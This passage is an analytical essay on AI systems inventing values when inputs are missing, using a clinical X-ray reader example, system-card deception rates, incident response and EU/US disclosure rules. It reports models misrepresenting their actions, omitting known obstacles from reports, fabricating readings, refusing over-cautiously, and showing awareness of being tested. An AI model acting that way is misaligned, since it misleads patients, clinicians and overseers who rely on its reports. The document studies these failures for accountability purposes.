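The first version looks complete, although two of its five entries have no basis. In the second, the doctor can see that the patient needs weighing before any dose that depends on weight, and that nobody has ruled out a penicillin allergy. An extension in HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* attaches the reason a value is missing to the empty field, so another hospital's software can read it too.

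### How readers respond to warnings and labels

Most AI products rely on a general disclaimer, such as a line under the chat box saying that the system can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

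Some readers take a disclaimer as a reason for trust. In the survey experiment *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated AI-generated content above the midpoint for trust despite the disclaimers, and one said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. People who saw the disclaimer as a banner at the top rated its influence at 3.11, compared with 3.12 for people who saw no disclaimer.

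A general disclaimer also appears on every output. If the clinic submits 20,000 X-rays a year and 1,000 uploads fail, staff see the disclaimer 19,000 times when the image did arrive, and they soon stop reading it. The notice "No X-ray reached the system, so there is no reading" would appear only for the 1,000 failed uploads.

The evidence for specific notices is better but thin. Blanchard and colleagues report that describing where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. They also list explicit statements that no source data exist among the cues that changed behaviour, citing a study in which AI-generated customer profiles answered questions that their data could not support. They doubt that an organisation's chatbot would make such a statement unprompted. The deployer's software can supply it instead, because it can check whether the file arrived.

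Expressions of uncertainty have less predictable effects. According to the literature summary in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), conveying uncertainty can reduce reliance on a model, and explanations can increase it. But the effect depends on how the uncertainty is shown. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing uncertainty for the answer as a whole made them less sure of their own final answers. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led them to open fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they took the marks as a sign that someone had already done the checking.

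Less reliance is not always better, either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 400-person experiment that tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced misplaced trust in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. A warning that also makes doctors doubt sound readings does much the same harm as over-abstention. None of these experiments tested "measured", "estimated" and "missing" labels on a record like the one above, so a deployer should try them on its own staff.

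A 2026 experiment at Lille University Hospital in France suggests that trainee doctors most need these disclosures. In *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis*, Le Guellec and colleagues rigged a language model to propose "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease that does not exist, as the most likely diagnosis for brain MRI scans. They then asked 41 physicians to diagnose the scans with the model's help. According to the headline of a Japanese news report by 山下 (2026), *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*, 44% of trainee doctors trusted the invented name.

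Eighteen of the 41 (44%) put the invented disease on their list of possible diagnoses, but "trusted" is too strong a word for this. Fifteen of those 18 still ranked the correct diagnosis first. Their median confidence in the invented disease was 37%, compared with 80% in their first choice. The model's help raised the whole group's accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who listed the disease gained as much as those who rejected it. Even so, listing an invented disease as a possible diagnosis can lead to needless tests.

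Of the 26 physicians with six months or less of training in neuroradiology, 18 (69%) listed the disease, while none of the 15 with more training did. With only 15 people in the more experienced group, its true rate could be as high as 18%. The experiment did not test labels, but it is a reason not to leave detection to the reader, since the staff who rely most on such a system are often the least able to spot invented information.

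### A standing statement for buyers

The US Census Bureau publishes how often it filled in missing answers for each item of a large household survey, so users can judge how complete the data are. A deployer or vendor can do the same for an AI system on one page. The product and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Missing-data statement | Chest X-ray reader, version 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name, in use since 12 October 2026 |
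| Output tested | The form that the product writes to the patient record, and the text on screen |
| Cases | 300 drawn at random from October's requests, each run once intact and once with each input removed or damaged (1,500 runs) |
| Counted as fabrication | Any unsupported value stated as fact, in any field or in the text |
| Known failures | Often reads a half-loaded X-ray as though it were whole; sometimes reports "no change" without an earlier scan |
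| Not tested | Scans of children |
| Last test | 2 November 2026 |
| Next test | 1 February 2027, or before any change to the model, prompt or form |

| Condition | Trials | Errors | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray absent | 300 | 0 fabrications | 0% (0–1.3%) |
| X-ray blank | 300 | 3 fabrications | 1.0% (0.3–2.9%) |
| Lower half of X-ray missing | 300 | 72 fabrications | 24.0% (19.5–29.1%) |
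| Earlier scan absent | 300 | 9 fabrications | 3.0% (1.6–5.6%) |
| Everything present | 300 | 12 over-abstentions | 4.0% (2.3–6.9%) |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, and have both a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit for no fabrications in 300 trials is therefore 1.3% here, slightly above the one-sided 0.99% given earlier.

### How a true statement can mislead

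A vendor could correctly summarise the four removal tests as 84 fabrications in 1,200 trials, or 7%, which hides the 24% rate for half-loaded images. If 5% of live requests have a gap and the gaps are split evenly among the four kinds, the vendor could also correctly advertise that only 0.35% of all outputs are fabricated. In *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, Gonehal, Wen and Novey similarly point out that two models summarising clinical evidence can both score 87% for supported claims and still differ in clinical safety. The buyer should ask for the fabrication counts for each input, then try the worst one. If the true rate is 24%, there is a 94% chance that ten half-loaded X-rays will produce at least one fabrication.

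Buyers also need to know what kind of output the vendor tested. Usman's results showed that a rate measured in prose is a poor predictor of the rate in a product that fills in forms. A buyer can ask for the schema used in the test and compare it with the delivered product's schema, looking first for required fields that accept only values from a fixed list.

Statements go out of date when the model changes, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge. The version name in the log of a live request should match the one on the statement. If the vendor cannot show that log, the buyer cannot tell which model the figures describe.

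Hedges are harder to check because they can disappear after the model has written them. In Vohra's test, Claude often wrote in the prose that there was no image but still named a disease in the diagnosis field, so a vendor that scored only the prose could count those outputs as honest. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people read a statement without hedges as a confident one. Removing the caveat therefore makes the value look more certain than it did in the model's own text. The buyer can check for this by sending a request with no image through the whole system and looking for the caveat on the screen, in the database and in any exported letter.

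### After a fabrication reaches users

Suppose a doctor discovers on 14 November that the clinic's system described an X-ray nobody had uploaded. The deployer should first stop the system from producing readings without an image, then find out how many other readings were invented. The stored lists of inputs show that uploads began failing on 3 November and that 40 readings since then had no image. Staff read all 40 and find that the system correctly reported the missing image in 34 and described a lung in six. Without the input lists, they would have to check the image archive for every reading since the last date uploads were known to work.

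In FHIR, they can search for records that carry the AI label. Searching provenance records alone is not enough, because these are optional and HL7 warns that an empty search does not mean AI was uninvolved. They also have to look for copies, which may be in referral letters, insurance claims or datasets used to train other models. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes how one invention spread. Researchers posted two fake papers about a disease they called bixonimania, and chatbots began to describe it as real. Other scientists had already cited the papers by the time the preprint server removed them.

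Staff should correct each record visibly instead of overwriting it, so that a later reader can understand why a patient received antibiotics. HL7's *ObservationStatus* (2021) provides the code `entered-in-error` for a released result that is withdrawn because it should never have existed, though someone may have acted on it. The code `corrected` is for a real result with a mistake in it. When the X-ray arrives, its reading should be a new entry.

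The clinic then has to tell the doctors who received the six readings, the patients whose care may have changed, and anyone outside the clinic who holds a copy. Each notice should identify the reading, say that no image existed, and state what to do next, such as repeating the scan. An email saying that "some AI outputs may have been inaccurate" would be another general disclaimer. Pointing to a correct source elsewhere may not protect the deployer from liability. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the right information was on the airline's website. In another Canadian case, a lawyer submitted citations invented by ChatGPT, and the court ordered her to pay costs and audit all of her files.

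Before switching the readings back on, the deployer should add the six cases to the removal test and rerun every condition, since a stricter check on uploads may also reject good scans. Passing all six cases would not be enough to show that the repair worked, because the true fabrication rate could still be as high as 39%. The deployer should also send buyers who hold the old statement a new one that lists the incident under known failures.

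## What developers publish, what the law requires and what is proposed

No EU or US law appears to require a company to publish how often its system invents a value when an input is missing, so a buyer who wants a missing-data statement mostly has to rely on the vendor's goodwill. The few public figures come from developers of large language models, who report them in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and known risks.

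### Missing images and broken tools in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the clearest early figures. In one test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. In another, it asked questions that needed a broken web-browsing tool. It measured how often the model's replies were deceptive, which it defines as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions. The reasoning version of GPT-5 was deceptive in 9% of missing-image cases and 11% of broken-tool cases, compared with 87% and 61% for its predecessor, o3.

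OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with important content removed, or with tools that were disabled or returned error codes, and rewarded it for reporting that it could not finish. The results are good evidence that training can greatly reduce this kind of fabrication, but weaker evidence about other kinds of missing information, because the tests closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, which covers many kinds of unanswerable question, GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

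GPT-5 was also tested in the *Mirage* study, where each model described missing images more than 60% of the time on average. The two results do not contradict each other, because the prompts and scoring differed, but they show that a deployer can't assume a 9% rate will hold for its own requests.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the missing-image problem had become much worse in GPT-5.2. The table shows deception rates for the reasoning versions of both models.

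| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Browsing tool returns an error | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Sample of real ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

A strict format was an instruction such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over abstaining, so the developer itself confirms that the output format can cause fabrication. The format is only part of the explanation, though, because GPT-5.1 did equally well with both formats, and GPT-5.2 was 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 even with the lenient one.

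The last row of the table shows why an overall rate is not enough. Deception in real traffic fell by almost four-fifths, but fabrication about missing images rose. If a rule had required only a single overall figure, GPT-5.2 would have counted as an improvement.

The 9% for GPT-5 and the 34% for GPT-5.1 don't show a reliable trend either, because the first card counted replies classified as deceptive, while the second measured whether the model attempted an answer. A reply that openly offered a guess might count only under the second measure.

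OpenAI's later system cards use different tests again. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimate deception in representative ChatGPT conversations, where missing images are presumably rare. The GPT-5.4 card reports that the model is worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context on health questions when information may be missing. The GPT-5.5 card reports a possible increase in fabricated facts, though OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations produced false positives.

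OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test where the task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable. A model fails if its final message does not acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The card's text gives only this ratio, and the failure rates appear in a chart. A deployer needs the rates because a tenfold improvement could be a drop from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. The card's section on deceiving users has one other test, which covers coding, and no test with a missing image.

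OpenAI ran these tests without the instruction it adds in its own products to prevent deceptive replies, so the results are more relevant to deployers who use the model through the API and write their own prompts.

OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on the broken search tool and on "blocker deception". The name suggests a test of whether a model admits what stopped it from finishing. OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a "blocker deception" section. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) says the November card's overview reports that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If so, GPT-6.2 is the second OpenAI release in a year to report failures less honestly than the model before it.

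OpenAI also presents some gap-filling as a feature. Its launch page for GPT-6 Astra describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. If nobody replies, the model proceeds on "sensible assumptions" where appropriate, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. This may suit a user planning a trip, but when the model is filling in a record, each assumption needs to be labeled.

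Anthropic tests how its models respond to a template with an unfilled placeholder, a kind of missing input that OpenAI's cards do not describe. A deployer's software can easily cause this, for example by sending "Summarise the history of {patient_name}" without inserting the name. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided hallucinating in 93.8% of cases with an absent attachment or unfilled placeholder, and in 84.8% of cases where the prompt referred to a missing tool. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 avoided hallucinating in 26.0% of the missing-tool cases.

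By those figures, the newer model still hallucinated in 6.2% and 15.2% of cases. The figures are also for a model from April 2026. Anthropic has released several models since, most recently the two in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so deployers should not apply the April figures to the current models.

Google and Meta have been less specific. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists hallucination among the general limitations of such models. Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 warns that outputs may be inaccurate. Neither card reports how often the model invents information when an image is missing or a tool is broken, and no such rate is known for either company's newest models.

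The published tests also leave out the faults that did the most damage in independent experiments. In OpenAI's tests, the browsing tools either returned an error or were unavailable, so the failure was signalled to the model. A harder test would use tool replies that report success but contain no usable data, or that contain only half a table or half an X-ray.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses incomplete data in several places, but only for high-risk systems. An amendment has postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that puts it on the market, which would be the vendor for the clinic's X-ray reader.

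| Article | What it requires | Bearing on a missing input |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | "Identification of relevant data gaps or shortcomings" that prevent compliance | Concerns the data used to train, validate and test the system |
| 13, instructions to deployers | The expected accuracy, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it | Should cover a missing input if it changes accuracy |
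| 15, accuracy and robustness | Systems "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Covers a failed upload in general terms, without a test or a limit |
| 26, duties of deployers | Input data that is "relevant and sufficiently representative", where the deployer controls it | Does not mention completeness |

Article 10 also requires datasets to be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". This applies to the data a system learns from, not to inputs that go missing after the sale. A developer could therefore meet the requirement with a perfect training set and still sell a program that describes X-rays nobody uploaded.

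Article 13 is the most useful to a buyer. It requires the vendor to state in the instructions the system's accuracy, the circumstances likely to change it and, when appropriate, the specifications for input data. If a vendor's own tests show that the program invents readings for 24% of half-loaded images, the vendor would struggle to argue that the instructions can omit this. A vendor that never ran the test could say it did not know about the problem, but it would also have to argue that a failed upload was not foreseeable, which is not very plausible.

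Even so, the article does not prescribe a removal test or a fabrication rate. A vendor could write "performance may be reduced if image data is incomplete" and claim to have described the circumstance. A clinic could not tell from that sentence whether the program will report the gap or invent a finding. Harmonised technical standards, which the Act relies on to turn its general duties into testable requirements, would be the natural place to fix this.

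Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty that the postponement does not affect. They must give companies that build on their models enough documentation for a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". This documentation does not go to the public, and the Act does not list how a model behaves when input is missing among the required contents.

### US rules on health software

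In the United States, the most detailed transparency rule for medical AI is HTI-1, issued by the Department of Health and Human Services. It applies to certified health record software that includes predictive decision support. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users access to 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include its intended use, the patients it suits, its known risks and limitations, how its validity was tested, and how often the developer updates it.

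The 31 facts do not include what the tool does when one of its inputs is blank. A developer could mention this under known limitations, but the rule does not require it. The rule also applies only to tools that the developer of the record software supplies, so a hospital that adds its own language model gets no list of facts about that model.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing this requirement as part of a deregulation package, HTI-5. Repeal would eliminate the only federal rule that puts such a list in front of clinicians. The direct loss for missing inputs would be small, since the list has never covered them. The indirect loss would be larger, because adding missing inputs to the existing list as a 32nd item would be much easier than creating a new duty.

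The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the problem more directly in its guidance on clinical decision-support software, finalized in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The 2022 text recommends that software show clinicians relevant unknowns, such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". Clinicians would see this disclosure with the individual output, which is almost exactly what a deployer should want.

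The recommendation is not binding, and it applies only to software whose maker wants it to fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. Software that analyses medical images is a device under the same law, so the clearest federal wording on missing inputs does not cover the clinic's X-ray reader, the example where it would help most.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI medical devices should submit and how they should label their products. It recommends describing the model's inputs, performance and known limitations. FDA reviewers can ask a maker for evidence about incomplete images, and perhaps often do, but the draft does not recommend that makers publish a fabrication rate.

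### Reporting guidelines

The most specific wording is in TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item reporting guideline published in 2024 for studies of clinical prediction models. Researchers use it to report how they handled missing data in their dataset and, in a separate item, how users should assess and handle "poor quality or unavailable input data" when they put the model into practice. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, adapts the checklist to language models and includes a similar item for studies where it applies.

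The second item separates gaps in the training data from gaps in a patient's data when the system is used, two problems that laws tend to merge. A study can explain in detail how it filled the gaps in its training data and still give no instructions for a patient whose blood test is missing. Under the guideline, the paper should cover both.

Medical journals may ask researchers to follow the checklist, but they can't hold a vendor to it if the vendor publishes no study. Researchers can also satisfy the item with an explanation instead of a test. A reviewer would probably accept "Clinicians should check that all inputs are present", although this leaves all the checking to clinicians.

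### The Texas settlement over a claimed error rate

Ordinary consumer law already covers a company that publishes a false hallucination rate. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data in real time.

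Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The attorney general alleged the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied breaking the law. The settlement included no fine, and no court ruled on whether the figure was true.

By the 3/n rule for tests with no errors, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support its claim with 95% confidence. At two minutes each, this would take 10,000 hours. A company can also lower the rate by defining "severe" more narrowly.

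The settlement runs for five years. If Pieces uses such figures in its marketing, it must explain what each metric means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and harmful uses, the kind of data used to train the model, and how users can monitor for inaccurate output.

A hospital could use these disclosures to find out whether the figure covered summaries of incomplete records. But the duty binds only one company, and the rules on metrics apply only if that company advertises them. Taken alone, this kind of enforcement makes it safest for a vendor to publish no rate, since competitors that publish none have nothing to explain.

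Texas has since passed a broader AI law, in force since January 2026. It lets the attorney general, after a complaint, demand a description of a system's inputs and outputs, the metrics its maker uses to evaluate it, and its known limitations. An investigator could therefore obtain the results of a removal test if the company had run one, but buyers have no right to demand them.

### Why the frontier safety laws do not help

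California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Neither law covers AI systems inventing information when data is missing. California defines catastrophic risks by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, including the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and the types of output it produces. A developer could comply fully without testing the model on a request with a missing image. Six invented X-ray readings at a clinic would not be a reportable incident under either law, even if the consequences for patients were serious.

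### What legislators and others propose

Most proposals would require more disclosure than current law, but nearly all stop at general limitations.

| Proposal | Who would disclose | Does it ask about missing inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Developers of widely used models | No; it asks for limitations, risks and performance |
| RISE Act | Developers who want protection from lawsuits | Not by name; it asks for known limitations and failure modes |
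| "Model facts" label from a16z | Developers of base models | No |
| Assessment question linked to the Council of Europe | Teams that carry out the assessment | It asks about missing data, but not for a fabrication rate |
| Usman's two fabrication measures | Model developers | Yes |

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, first introduced in the US House of Representatives in December 2023, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure standards on subjects including a model's training data, limitations and benchmark performance. It also singles out areas such as medicine, where inaccurate answers are especially risky. The Commission could decide that the standards cover tests of how a model responds when input is missing. Otherwise, a developer could report only the model's accuracy on complete questions.

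Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when a doctor or lawyer relies on their product and a client is harmed, provided the developers publish technical documentation and tell professional users about known limitations and failure modes. Inventing a reading for a missing X-ray is clearly a failure mode. But developers would only have to disclose the failures they know about, so a developer that has never tested its product with an input missing has less to disclose. Unless a court or regulator insisted on such tests, the bill could reward developers for skipping them.

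The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has proposed a "model facts" label, similar to the nutrition label on food. It would state who built a model, when they released it, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, its languages and the kinds of input and output it supports. The firm has an interest in avoiding stricter rules because it invests in AI companies, many of them small, that would bear the cost. Listing the inputs a model supports is still a reasonable start, but the label would not show whether the model reports that an image is missing or invents a diagnosis.

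The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. One of the assessment questionnaires associated with its work includes a question on missing data. Answering it can lead a team to discuss the problem before launch, when changes are easier to make. However, a team can write a sensible answer without running the system.

Only researchers have asked developers to publish fabrication rates. The most direct proposal, from Usman, is that developers publish these rates for forms with and without escape values. This covers only one cause of missing-data failures, so developers would also need to publish rates for absent images, broken tools and partial data.

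### Should reporting be compulsory?

The main argument for making publication mandatory is that buyers cannot see the failure, which will never appear in a pilot project where every upload succeeds. Competition therefore doesn't correct it, and an honest vendor that publishes a 3% failure rate may lose business to a rival that publishes nothing. Another argument is that OpenAI's tests keep changing, although its system cards have reported useful figures, including unflattering ones. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across cards, since policies, graders and datasets change.

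The tests are also cheap to run. If each of the 1,500 runs in the invented X-ray statement uses 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the computing would cost $66 at Anthropic's stated prices for Fable 5.2. The input would cost $36, at $8 per million tokens, and the output $30, at $40 per million. Checking the replies costs much more. One person spending two minutes on each reply would need 50 hours, and someone also has to prepare the cases.

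A common objection is that developers will train their models for the test. GPT-5 seems to be an example, with low rates of invention on tests that resembled its training. Such training is useful if it teaches a model to notice missing images in general, but not if the model learns to handle only the published cases. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping some cases secret, replacing them regularly and varying the kind of missing data. It would also have to require developers to report the over-abstention rate, or a developer could pass by training the model to refuse.

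Keeping test cases secret may not be enough if models can tell they are being tested. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found signs of this awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found them in 50.6% of its own samples at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model, given this awareness and the short testing period. These tests concerned sabotage and strategic deception, and a missing image gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. The findings are still a good reason to prefer test cases drawn from real requests and to check published rates against what deployers see in use.

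A stronger objection is that the result depends on the deployer's forms and tools. GPT-5.2's fabrication rates differed so much between lenient and strict formats that seeing only the lower rate would badly mislead a buyer. Developers could respond by reporting results under several fixed conditions, including a strict format, which deployers could use as a warning about where to test. Car makers similarly publish fuel consumption under standard conditions, although nobody drives in exactly those conditions. The comparison is imperfect because changing the form raised GPT-5.5's fabrication rate from near zero to the maximum, while a different driving style rarely affects fuel consumption that much.

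The burden on small firms is easy to exaggerate, but fifty hours of reading is still a nuisance for a company of five people, and it recurs whenever the model, prompt or form changes. Exempting firms by revenue, as the frontier safety laws do, would work poorly here, because a small vendor may sell software that reads X-rays while a large one sells software that recommends films. Basing the duty on the harm a wrong output could cause would make more sense. A public set of test cases and scoring software would reduce the work for everyone, if someone kept them up to date.

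Companies may also object that disclosure reveals trade secrets. A fabrication rate reveals very little about how a system works, but the prompt, schema and test cases reveal more, and a buyer needs at least the schema to interpret the rate. Vendors could publish the rates and conditions and give buyers the schema under a confidentiality agreement, as they already do with security audits.

In the United States, requiring a statement also raises a constitutional question about compelled speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In December 2025, the AI company xAI sued California over a law on disclosing training data, on free-speech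 and trade-secret grounds.

A count of how often a system gave a value with no image present looks much closer to a factual disclosure than a statement of a company's views on hate speech does. A legislature that wants the rule to survive a legal challenge should ask for that count in words anyone can check, such as "gave a reading in 3 of 300 cases with no image". The term in OpenAI's cards, "deception rate", implies a judgement that a company could dispute.

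On balance, there is a good case for compulsory reporting where a fabricated value could seriously harm someone, as in medicine, credit and public benefits, but a weak one for most other uses. No study has yet shown that publishing fabrication rates reduces fabrication in use or changes what buyers choose, so legislatures would be sensible to start with a narrow requirement and measure its effects.

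### Developer or deployer?

A developer can test its model once on behalf of thousands of customers, and only the developer can retrain it. But the developer cannot know that a vendor's form has no escape value, or that a hospital's database returns `ok` with half the rows missing. The vendor that assembles the product knows the form and the tool connections. The clinic knows how often uploads fail and sees what happens when they do, but it probably has no staff who could run 1,500 trials.

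Whoever sets a product's prompt, form and tool connections should have to publish the product's fabrication rates. For most buyers, that is the vendor. Figures from the developer alone would describe the product in a form that nobody uses, and the clinic has the least expertise to find faults that others built in. The developer should publish the model's rates under standard conditions, including required fields and tools that report success without returning data, so that the vendor knows where to look for problems. The clinic should keep its lists of missing inputs and report fabrications to the vendor.

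This division no longer holds when a customer changes the product. If the clinic adds a required field with no option for "unknown", the vendor's rate no longer applies, and the clinic has in effect become the designer. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, though it is doubtful whether one extra field would count as substantial. Vendors could avoid much of the dispute by locking the fields they have tested, or by supplying the removal test so that the clinic can rerun it after a change.
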